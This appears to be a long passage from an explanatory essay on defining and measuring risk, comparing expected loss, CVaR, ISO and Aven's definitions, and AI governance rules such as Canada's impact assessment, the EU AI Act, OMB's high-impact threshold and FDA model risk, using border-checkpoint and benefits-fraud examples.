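An agency that wants a single number that still reflects disasters can average the worst cases alone. An example is a million cases of each of the two losses from the start of this section.

1. With a 10 per cent chance of losing 10, about 100,000 cases lose 10 and the rest lose nothing. The worst 0.1 per cent is 1,000 cases, and all of them lose 10, so their average is 10.
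2. With a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000, about one case loses 1,000,000. The worst 0.1 per cent consists of that case and 999 that lose nothing, so the average is 1,000.

This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). To calculate it, the analyst picks a share of cases, such as 0.1 per cent, and takes the mean loss over the cases in that share with the largest losses. The choice of share strongly affects the result.

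| Cases averaged | 10% chance of losing 10 | One-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 |
| Worst 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Worst 1% | 10 | 100 |
| Worst 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Worst one in a million | 10 | 1,000,000 |

An agency that averaged the worst 10 per cent would see no difference between the two. Plain value at risk, the loss that only the chosen share of cases exceeds, can even make the rare loss look safer. At 0.1 per cent it is 10 for the frequent loss and zero for the rare one, because far fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases incur the rare loss. The quantiles that Manski and Tetenov suggested looking at alongside the mean miss rare losses in the same way.

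*Risk Quantization by Magnitude and Propensity* (2021) compares a 10 per cent chance of losing 1,000 with a 50 per cent chance of losing 200. Both have an expected loss of 100, but the average loss over the worst 10 per cent of cases is 1,000 for the first and 200 for the second.

These examples are evidence against multiplying impact by likelihood, but they don't yet show that two numbers are too few. If only one event can do harm, its impact and likelihood determine the whole risk curve and every CVaR. The CVaR is the impact times p/q if the likelihood p is smaller than the chosen share q, and otherwise it is the impact. An agency could use this rule as the function that NIST does not specify.

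When several things can go wrong, one overall likelihood and one average impact are not enough to work out how large the worst losses are. The two checkpoint systems have the same expected loss, but over the one-in-a-million share of travellers with the largest losses, the average loss is 10,990 for the system that occasionally admits a bomber and 1,000 for the stricter one.

### Uncertainty ahead of probability

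ISO's *Risk management* (2018), or ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where an effect is a deviation from the expected. NIST uses the same wording in its documents on enterprise risk. ISO's newer vocabulary of risk (2022) keeps the definition and describes uncertainty as a deficiency of information, which it calls the root source of risk. If a border agency has no idea how many impostors arrive, NIST's impact-and-likelihood definition treats that as a problem in estimating the likelihood, while ISO's treats the agency's ignorance as the source of the risk.

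However, it isn't obvious what "the expected" means. Suppose an agency aims to clear each traveller in 60 seconds, but each one reliably takes 70. The result deviates from the aim by ten seconds but matches what everyone predicts, and nobody is uncertain about it. Aven (2011), in *On the new ISO guide on risk management terminology*, argued that ISO's earlier vocabulary, Guide 73, failed in several ways. A third edition of ISO's *Risk management* is in preparation, and the comment period for the committee draft has closed.

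According to Kaplan, one of the first committees of the Society for Risk Analysis spent four years trying to define "risk", then gave up and advised authors to choose their own definitions and explain them. *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2018), written by a later committee, lists seven definitions in words, which range from "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" to the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainties about them. A separate list gives ways to measure or describe risk, including the combination of probability and severity, the triplets and the expected loss. The committee warns that none of these measures or descriptions is "risk itself".

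On this view, impact and likelihood are a way to measure risk and do not define it. NIST's wording fits this view fairly well, since it calls risk a "measure of the extent" to which something is under threat. A defender of the glossary would say that the extent of the threat is the risk, and that NIST has used the word "risk" for the measure instead. The distinction matters in practice because an assessor who treats the product of impact and likelihood as a measurement of risk, rather than as the risk itself, still has to ask what it missed.

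Aven (2016), in *Risk assessment and risk management*, sets out what a fuller description would contain. Workers on an offshore oil platform face gas leaks and blowouts, the effects of these on their lives and health, and the fact that nobody knows which will happen. That is the risk. To describe it, an assessor gives three things:

(C′, Q, K)

C′ is the consequences she has chosen to look at, such as the number of deaths. Q is a measure of her uncertainty about them, usually a probability. K is the background knowledge that supports C′ and Q, along with a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. The workers still face any harm she didn't think to include in C′.

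For Aven, a probability of 0.1 means that the assessor is as uncertain about the event as she would be about drawing one particular ball from an urn of ten. She can always come up with such a number, but it may suggest more knowledge than she has. Suppose she knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and that 0.5 is its most likely value. Many probability distributions fit that description, and if she picks one, she is assuming things she doesn't know. Instead of a single probability, she could give upper and lower bounds, or her best figure with a statement of how well supported it is. Aven judges the support by whether the assumptions are justified, how much reliable and relevant data there is, whether experts agree, and how well they understand the phenomena involved.

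*Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* defines food as safe if the probabilities of harm are small enough and the knowledge behind them is strong enough. A tiny probability based on little knowledge is not enough.

### Two recommendations with the same 5 per cent

An officer works at two desks, each with different face-matching software. According to the manual at each desk, a "match" has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

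| | Established software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the 5% | 100 errors in 2,000 results that staff followed up | Average of two experts' estimates, 1% and 9% |
| Data from this desk | Two years' worth | None |
| Main assumption | Next year's impostors resemble last year's | Impostors here resemble those in the manufacturer's test |
| Understanding | Staff know which photographs cause trouble | The manufacturer hasn't disclosed how the software works |

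Suppose that admitting an impostor causes a loss of 10 and a perfect check causes a loss of 0.6. Accepting a "match" at either desk has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than 0.6. Under the acceptance rule, the officer should accept at both desks, and the risk is the same at each.

In Aven's view, the risk at the two desks isn't the same, and the agency would notice the difference over a year. Out of 10,000 matches at the established desk, about 500 will be wrong. At the new desk, about 100 will be wrong if the optimistic expert is right, and about 900 if the pessimistic one is.

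The difference also affects what the agency should do first. If it checks 100 results from the new software, it will probably find about one error or about nine, which will show it which expert to believe. If the error rate is 1 per cent, it should keep accepting the results, at an expected loss of 0.1 per traveller, and if the rate is 9 per cent, it should check everyone, at a loss of 0.6. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the trial reduces the average loss from 0.5 to about 0.35 per traveller, or from 5,000 to roughly 3,500 over the year. The same trial at the established desk would almost certainly not change the agency's decision.

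A supporter of expected loss can reply that this calculation used only probabilities. It gave each expert's figure a weight of one half, in the way that Kaplan and Garrick put probabilities on frequencies, and nobody had to describe the knowledge as weak. This is fair if the agency can defend the weights. But both experts may have relied on the same assumption, for instance that nobody at this border uses a passport photograph that blends two people's faces. If someone does, the true rate could be far above 9 per cent. *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* argues for recording more than probabilities mainly because the background knowledge can hide uncertainties like this one.

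Aven doesn't specify how to weigh probability against strength of knowledge, so an officer can't tell from the account whether a well-supported probability of 5 per cent is better or worse than a poorly supported one of 3 per cent. Aven leaves such comparisons to managers' judgement, and two managers may well judge differently.

*The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) tries to be more exact by judging each claim about a risk on both how probable it is and whether it holds across all the relevant alternatives, such as other reasonable models. This gives four combinations. The paper considers one of them, the "likely but fragile" claim, a common failure in how institutions manage their models, because good overall performance can hide a weakness in particular conditions. The 5 per cent at the new desk is fragile in this sense because it depends on which expert one believes.

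### What averages can and cannot carry

Someone who fears large losses can still express risk as a single number by replacing each loss with a utility, a value that shows how bad the loss is for her, and averaging the utilities. If her dislike of a loss grows with the square of its size, the 10 per cent chance of losing 10 scores 0.1 × 100 = 10, and the one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 scores 1,000,000. With a much milder aversion, where the loss is raised to the power 1.1, the scores are about 1.3 and 4.0. The rare disaster scores worse in both cases, but the choice of exponent determines whether it is 100,000 times worse or about three times worse.

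Kaplan and Garrick give the formula for this method but object that it discards a great deal of information, and they ask whether it would be better to look at the curves directly. But officials who look at two crossing curves still have to choose one, and their choice implies some view of how much worse a large loss is. A utility function at least makes that view explicit, so others can dispute it.

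One argument for using averages is that an agency makes the same choice many times. This argument is stronger for some losses than for others. Aven and colleagues accept it to a degree, saying that expected consequences can be informative for large populations. If each of a million travellers has a 10 per cent chance of losing 10, the expected total loss is 1,000,000, and the actual total will usually be within about 0.3 per cent of that.

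The rare loss has the same expected total over a million travellers, but the average is a poor guide to the actual total. There is a 37 per cent chance of no disaster, a 37 per cent chance of one and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. The agency would need about 110 billion travellers for the total to be as predictable as it is for the small loss. Averaging over many travellers doesn't remove the uncertainty about the new software's error rate either, because the rate is the same unknown number for every traveller. If the agency believed the wrong expert about that rate, its estimate is wrong for every match.

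A defender of two numbers can cite ISO, even though its best-known definition of risk mentions neither likelihood nor impact. InterPARES Trust's *ISO 73, 2009* reproduces text from Guide 73, including a note, also used by NIST, that people often express risk through consequences and likelihood. ISO 31000 has a similar note but adds the sources of risk and potential events, which brings it closer to the triplets. Guide 51, ISO's guide for product safety, uses the two numbers in the definition itself, defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The disagreement is mostly over whether an assessor may consider only those two numbers.

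### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment to work out triplets in practice. It became prominent in the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power. The analyst traces a chain of failures and multiplies the probabilities along it. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pump fails in one break out of 100, both happen together once in 100,000 years. She then estimates the damage the chain would cause, and repeats this for every chain she can find.

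Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why this is hard for general-purpose AI. Engineers can measure the failure rates of a power grid's generators and transformers separately and then combine them, but a modern neural network doesn't divide into such parts. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

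Their method therefore starts from an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and traces how any of these could lead to harm in society. For each pathway to harm, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there are no records from which to calculate exact figures. The assessor also writes down the evidence and assumptions, which correspond to Aven's K. A workbook combines the estimates for all the assessed risks into a report card. Wisakanto and colleagues advise leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen dangers, rather than assigning them a probability as Kaplan and Garrick would have.

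Ranges for likelihood and impact show the assessor's uncertainty, but multiplying them gives a much wider range. Suppose the assessor puts the yearly chance of an accident between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and the deaths it would cause between 1,000 and 10,000. The expected number of deaths per year is then between 0.01 and 1. A regulator with a limit of 0.1 could conclude only that the system might exceed it.

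*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also starts from Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, alongside ISO's Guide 51. It then defines AI risk as a combination of the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse and the severity of their outcomes. This definition omits the scenarios, though an analyst still needs them to estimate likelihood and severity.

*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (2026) applies one of these fuller definitions to autonomous vessels, which must avoid collisions and running aground. Its description of risk has four parts: a list of hazardous events, a list of severity levels, the probability of each pairing of event and severity, and the background knowledge behind those probabilities. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes with a table of probabilities for each, computes the probabilities of the pairings for a given state of the vessel.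 The background knowledge includes the structure of the diagram and the judgements used to fill in the tables. The paper acknowledges that the network can't represent how uncertain this knowledge is. If one route's probabilities came from years of traffic records and another's from a guess, the network would output both in the same form, and the vessel couldn't tell which were better supported.

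## Rules that put the consequence first

Aven would add a judgement about the strength of the evidence to likelihood and impact. Several governments instead base most of an agency's duties on the harm a decision can do, and consider likelihood second or not at all. Under such a rule, a benefits agency deciding how closely to supervise its fraud-flagging software starts with how a stopped payment affects the person who needed the money, rather than with the software's error rate.

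One argument for putting the consequence first is that likelihood is easy to understate. The people who estimate it often want the project to go ahead, and they usually have to estimate it before anyone has used the system. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lowest from managers, though nobody disputed that losing a shuttle would kill the crew. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

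The other argument is about rights. If a few of 100,000 claimants lose a right, the average loss per claimant is very small, but each of those few loses the right entirely. Administrative law already reflects this concern to some extent. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes procedural fairness as requiring more when a decision is more significant and has a greater impact on rights and interests. A claimant facing eviction is owed stronger procedural protections than someone disputing a parking permit, even if officials make fewer mistakes about evictions.

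### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated decision system, even if an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the rules cover any score, summary or recommendation that an officer sees while making a decision, so they would cover the fraud flags.

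In its version of May 2026, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, and each answer earns points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions cover effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, including how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed. None of the six areas is devoted to how often the system is wrong, though some questions touch on its performance and data quality.

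The level depends on the department's total as a percentage of 169. Up to 25 per cent is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50 is Level II (moderate), up to 75 is Level III (high), and above 75 is Level IV (very high). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and privacy measures. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of those points deducts 15 per cent from its risk score.

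Suppose the fraud-flagging software scores 90 points for risk, or 53 per cent, which puts it at Level III. If the department has 61 mitigation points, just under 80 per cent, the software stays at Level III. With 62 points, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and it drops to Level II. The extra point could come from a better audit trail, which would not reduce the harm a stopped payment does to the claimant.

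The score also depends on much besides consequences. A system that scored the maximum for impact and decision and zero elsewhere would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, and reach only Level II, while one that scored zero for those two and the maximum elsewhere would have 109 points, or 64 per cent, and reach Level III. Real systems are unlikely to score so unevenly, but the data questions alone can add more points than the impact questions. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for safeguards it can't confirm, but not for the risk questions, where a department that knows little about its system can get a lower level than one that has investigated it.

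The level determines the duties. In the directive's text of April 2023, they included these:

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published details of the system | Notice and published details of the system |
| Explanation | General, published | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
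| Final decision | May be automatic | May be automatic | By a human | By a human |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The extra mitigation point could therefore decide whether a human has to make the final decision to stop a payment.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to require a notice at every level and an assistant deputy minister's approval at Levels I and II. It also proposed that humans be able to override the system at every level, but kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. By May 2026, the tool's page cited subsection numbers that match neither text, so the government has evidently amended the directive again. A department should therefore take its exact duties from the current appendix. According to the tool's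 page, the type of outside review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) has the reviewer check the department's answers first, and stop if any discrepancy would require a new assessment. This is a sensible protection against optimistic answers, but Level I systems get no such review, so it can't catch answers optimistic enough to produce a Level I rating.

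### The EU's list of uses

The European Union's AI Act defines risk much as NIST does, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Yet a company can find out most of its duties without calculating either. The Act prohibits some practices and requires openness about others. Its heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products and AI for uses listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and border control. In effect, the legislators already judged probability and severity for whole classes of uses.

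The builder of a high-risk system must then manage its risks, document it, govern its data and design it so that people can oversee it. Likelihood matters at this stage because managing risks requires estimating them, but a low estimate doesn't by itself take a system off the high-risk list.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk. A system may be exempt if it doesn't materially influence a decision, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is never exempt. The passport checkpoint falls largely outside the list. Annex III excludes software whose sole purpose is to confirm a person's identity, and its entry on border control excludes the verification of travel documents. Software that searches a crowd for a wanted man is on the list, but software that compares a traveller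 with his own passport probably isn't, even though a mistake by the second could let the same man through.

None of the duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU first amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley, another law firm, dates the adoption of the final text to 29 June 2026 and notes that it keeps the Act's structure and risk-based approach. The amendments took effect in late July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The benefits agency's supplier has another year before its duties begin, and the delay doesn't depend on how often a system is wrong. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also reports two new prohibitions, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI that generates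 intimate images of people without their explicit consent and AI that generates material depicting child sexual abuse.

A system's risk classification doesn't settle what kind of human oversight it needs. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises that oversight should be proportionate to the risk to individuals and society, with formal and fail-safe procedures where the risk to people's rights is high and lighter ones elsewhere. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) distinguish three arrangements, in which a person keeps ultimate authority over the system and its aims, takes part in individual decisions, or watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. They reserve the last for low-risk tasks, such as processing reports of non-serious side effects in a clinical trial.

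### A principal basis for the decision

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the US budget office (OMB), tells federal agencies how to govern their own use of AI. It sets a single threshold, "high-impact". The Biden administration memo it replaced had two labels, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

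An AI system is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. ML Strategies (2025), a consultancy, lists civil rights, privacy, housing, credit, employment and health among the areas this covers. The threshold depends on how far the decision rests on the output and how much the decision matters, so an agency can't avoid the high-impact label by showing that the software is rarely wrong.

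OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. A software flag is a principal basis for the decision if caseworkers stop payments mainly because of it. It may not be if it only moves a claim up the queue and an investigator then collects bank records and interviews the claimant. That depends largely on what the investigator does with the records. An agency might describe the flag as one input among several even when caseworkers accept 90 per cent of flags.

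OMB lists uses of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An official who thinks a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must also publish a summary of each such finding, as far as the law allows.

For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public. Someone who did not work on the system reviews the impact assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply.

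Small pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them and they meet some other conditions, but in Canada a pilot that affects real clients is covered. A chief AI officer may also waive a requirement if the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. Weighing those risks still involves likelihood, because nobody can judge whether a safeguard does more harm than good without some idea of how often each harm would happen.

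### Influence and consequence in drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grades what OMB treats as a yes-or-no question. Its draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI models that produce evidence for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The central idea comes from V&V 40, a 2018 standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) for computer models of medical devices. In both documents, model risk combines model influence, which is how much the model's evidence contributes to a decision relative to other evidence, with decision consequence, which is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be.

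The FDA's draft sets out seven steps. The company states the question it wants to answer, defines the model's role in answering it, and assesses the model risk. It then plans how to show that the model is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for its role. The company needs more evidence when the model risk is higher.

In a hypothetical trial of a new blood thinner, the company wants to know which participants should start on half the usual dose, because too much of the drug can cause bleeding in the brain. A model uses each participant's weight, kidney function and other medicines to recommend a full or half dose.

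- In the first design, the recommendation alone sets the dose. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high.
- In the second, each participant first takes a tiny test dose, and a doctor measures how fast the drug leaves the blood before choosing. The consequence is the same, but the influence is lower, and the model risk might be medium.

Influence resembles the probability that an operator accepts a recommendation, which affects expected loss. If p is the chance that the model wrongly recommends a full dose, a is the chance that the doctor follows such a recommendation, and c is the harm if she does, the expected loss per participant is p × a × c. Suppose p is 0.02, c is 100, and a is 0.9 in the first design. The expected loss is then 1.8, and it falls to 0.2 if the blood measurement reduces a to 0.1.

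However, influence is better judged by how often doctors follow wrong recommendations than by their overall acceptance rate. If doctors follow every correct recommendation, they accept 99.8 per cent of all recommendations in the first design and 98.2 per cent in the second. The two rates are almost the same because most recommendations are right, yet the expected loss differs ninefold. Influence is also judged by how the company has arranged the decision, but a doctor who never looks at the blood measurement will act as if the model were the only evidence.

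The FDA leaves p, the model's error rate, out of model risk because model risk determines how much proof of accuracy the company must provide. If p were included, a company could reduce the proof required by asserting that its model was accurate. Suppose the trial's safety board will tolerate an expected loss of 0.2 per participant. The first design needs p to be at most about 0.0022, and the second only 0.02. If a model makes no errors in n test cases, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below roughly 3/n. The first design would therefore need about 1,350 cases without an error, and the second about 150. The FDA sets no such formula, but the example shows why greater influence calls for more testing even when the harm is the same. Likelihood still matters, but the company has to show through testing that it is low.

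### Finding hazards without probabilities

Some engineers would search for dangers without using probabilities. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls what. She considers four ways each control action could be unsafe: nobody takes it when it is needed, someone takes it when it is dangerous, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. At the checkpoint, the officer might open the gate before the result appears, or open it for one traveller while the screen still shows the previous traveller's "match". The analyst then works out how each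 unsafe action could happen and writes a requirement to prevent it, such as clearing the screen after every traveller. Nobody has to estimate how often officers read the wrong result, which makes STPA useful for new systems with no accident records. But STPA doesn't show which requirements to pay for first, so an agency with a limited budget needs another way to choose.

### Many small harms and one grave one

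Under an expected-loss rule, enough small harms can outweigh a large one. With the 10-to-1 ratio that the Calgary researchers used to illustrate their formula, eleven needless inspections are worse than one impostor. The same is true at any ratio, so if a bombing counts as a million needless inspections, a million and one of them are worse than a bombing.

Many people find this conclusion repugnant. In a well-known example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's complaint is nearly as strong as his. On this view, convenience at the border can never outweigh a death, however many travellers it benefits.

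But applied strictly, the rule would stop most of ordinary life. Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that anyone who accepts a speed limit higher than the safest one already allows the convenience of many to outweigh some deaths. If the border software lets in one bomber per 100 million travellers, stopping him would require inspecting all 100 million by hand. At ten minutes each, the inspections would take about 1,900 years in total, or about 24 lifetimes of 80 years. A bombing could kill more than 24 people, so the inspections might still be worth it, but the time they take is clearly relevant.

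The disagreement depends partly on when one looks at the harm. Before anyone travels, each person weighs a tiny chance of death against a sure ten-minute delay, and might reasonably accept the risk to avoid the delay. The two complaints are then similar in size, and Scanlon's example doesn't apply. After the bombing, the victims have lost their lives and the others have saved ten minutes. Someone who thinks only the first comparison matters will multiply impact by likelihood, while someone who thinks the victims' complaint is about death, rather than a small chance of it, will not.

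The first comparison is more persuasive when the same people share the benefits and the danger, as drivers and passengers mostly do. With the fraud-flagging software, taxpayers get the savings but honest claimants lose their rent money. If the software keeps flagging the same kind of claimant, such as people with irregular wages, some claimants will lose payments repeatedly while others never do, and an average over all claimants doesn't show this.

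### Who sets the ratio

The benefits agency already weighs two harms against each other. Its software flags 2,000 payments a year, about 1,400 correctly and 600 wrongly. If the agency stops every flagged payment and thinks the policy worthwhile, it has decided, probably without ever saying so, that wrongly stopping one honest claimant's payment is less bad than letting 2.3 fraudulent payments through.

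It is hard to settle who should decide what level of risk is acceptable. NIST leaves risk tolerance to law, industry norms and the organisation. A supplier knows its system best, but it pays for safety measures while others suffer most of the harm. Judges are used to weighing such interests, but usually only after someone has been hurt. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, quote the European Commission's view, from 2000, that judging an acceptable level of risk is "an eminently political responsibility". They conclude that regulators should provide detailed guidance and that people affected by a system should have a say in which risks are acceptable.

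Governments have been slow to set standards for automated decisions. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness who had worked on the Canadian directive recalled that people looked for the standard they would have to meet, but that nobody had developed one. For example, the directive requires a department to test for bias but leaves it to decide how much bias is too much.

### "As far as possible"

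The debate over when a company may stop reducing a risk is older in Europe. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required companies to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino think this standard is unworkable, and their main evidence comes from medical devices.

European law on medical devices also requires makers to reduce risks "as far as possible", but defines this as reducing them as far as possible without harming the balance of benefit and risk. For example, an electrosurgical tool would be safer at a power too low to cut, but the law doesn't require makers to sell it that way. The European Commission left this definition out of its AI proposal. It had also resisted any consideration of cost in 2010, when it objected to an international standard that let device makers reduce risks only as far as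 was reasonably practicable. The European version of the standard then ruled out economic considerations.

The bodies that certify devices reported that they no longer knew when a maker could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised companies to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. Fraser and Bello y Villarino take this as evidence that a strict rule can lead companies to hide how they weigh costs rather than stop weighing them. The certifiers and consultants had an interest in a looser rule, and their complaints don't show that patients were worse off. They do show that the rule was hard to apply, and if companies hide their economic analysis, regulators can't challenge it.

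The alternative is reasonableness, as in the law of negligence. Courts consider how likely the harm is, how severe it would be, what a precaution would cost and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. In a 1947 American case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand expressed most of this as a formula. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. P × L is the expected loss. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that courts rarely calculate it and mostly try to avoid an obvious disproportion between the precaution and the risk.

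The benefits agency wrongly stops 540 payments a year, at an estimated loss of $1,000 each. Suppose that each extra round of review costs $150,000 a year and catches half of the remaining errors. Under a reasonableness standard, the agency should pay for a second review, which prevents 270 errors and $270,000 in losses, but it can decline a third, which prevents another 135 errors and $135,000 in losses. Under "as far as possible", it would have to pay for the third, and then for a fourth and a fifth, with no obvious end. If the agency counts evictions and raises the estimated loss to $5,000 per error, it must pay for the third, fourth and fifth reviews even under the reasonableness standard, and can stop only before the sixth. The number of reviews required therefore depends heavily on the estimated loss per error, which the agency has an interest in keeping low.

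Reasonableness can also be the stricter standard. A system's dangers may still outweigh its benefits even after its maker has reduced every risk as far as possible. If, after five reviews, the fraud software still cost honest claimants more than it saved the public, a reasonable agency would switch it off.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, wanted to limit the duty to the risks "most likely to occur". This would have put likelihood first and could have let a company ignore a rare but deadly failure. The European Parliament wanted the duty to cover reasonably foreseeable risks, and wanted companies to involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 is a compromise. It requires companies to deal with known and reasonably foreseeable risks, but only those that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical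 information. Companies must eliminate or reduce those risks as far as is "technically feasible", and someone must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act does not specify how to weigh cost in that judgment.

### The price of ignoring likelihood

Supporters of expected loss reply that oversight is limited, and that a rule based only on consequences directs it to the wrong cases. Suppose the benefits agency also runs software that approves home oxygen equipment. Each system handles 100,000 cases a year. The agency's only review team can check 10,000 cases in total, and it catches every error in the cases it checks.

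| | Oxygen equipment | Benefit payments |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from each error | 1,000 | 10 |
| Errors per year | 1 | 540 |
| Expected loss per year | 1,000 | 5,400 |
| Loss prevented by reviewing 10,000 random cases | 100 | 540 |

Under a consequence-first rule, the team reviews the oxygen software, where it will most likely find nothing all year. Reviewing the benefit payments instead would prevent more than five times as much harm. Review can also cause harm by delaying urgent medical decisions, as Kandikatla and Radeljić concede, though they favour matching oversight to risk. If a reviewer takes two days to confirm a correct approval, the patient goes without oxygen during that time.

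Likelihood is also hard to leave out entirely. Almost any system could do grave harm in some chain of events. For example, an email filter could discard a tenant's last appeal against eviction. The Canadian guide puts spam filters outside the directive, presumably because such harm is improbable and a filter doesn't ordinarily decide anything about anyone's rights. People who draw up lists of dangerous uses have to make judgements like this, so a rule that appears to ignore likelihood may depend on an estimate they made in advance and didn't record.

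Defenders of consequence-first rules can answer that the table depends on the figure of one oxygen error a year. If the true number were six, the team would do more good with the oxygen software, and the shuttle managers' estimate was off by far more than a factor of six. The agency can partly test the figure by having its team do a one-time review of 10,000 random oxygen cases. If the software is wrong once in 100 cases, the team will find about 100 errors, and the agency will know that its estimate was far too low. But if there are six errors a year among 100,000 cases, the team has a better than even chance of finding none of them.

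## Whether two quantities rank risks correctly

The argument for sending reviewers to the benefit payments rather than the oxygen equipment was based on multiplying the probability of an error by its impact. NIST's definition also allows other ways to combine likelihood and impact, which can rank the same risks differently.

### Three functions and three orders

*Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) lists three functions for scoring the risks of AI in health care. Likelihood l and severity s both range from 0 to 1. The functions are the mean, (l + s) / 2; the product, l × s; and l × s², which gives severity more weight. In an example with invented figures, a hospital's software can do three kinds of harm.

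| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Mean | Product | l × s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless blood test | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| Mild drug reaction | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.081 |
| Delayed treatment | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.144 |

The delayed treatment ranks last by the mean, second by the product and first by l × s². A hospital that can fix only one problem would fix the drug reaction under the first two functions and the delayed treatment under the third.

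Only the product of likelihood l and severity s gives the expected loss, and only if l is a probability and s is proportional to the harm. Squaring the severity suits someone who strongly wants to avoid large losses. The mean of likelihood and severity is harder to defend, because a harm with a severity of 1 scores at least 0.5 however unlikely it is. An almost impossible death would therefore outrank a 70 per cent chance of a needless blood test with a severity of 0.2, which scores 0.45.

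Brayé and colleagues leave the choice of function to the experts who assess each system. The experts set a ceiling for each ethical requirement, such as transparency or non-discrimination, and rate how closely each risk relates to each requirement. A program then looks for the highest risk scores that keep the weighted average for each requirement under its ceiling. The experts can use these scores as targets when deciding which risks to reduce.

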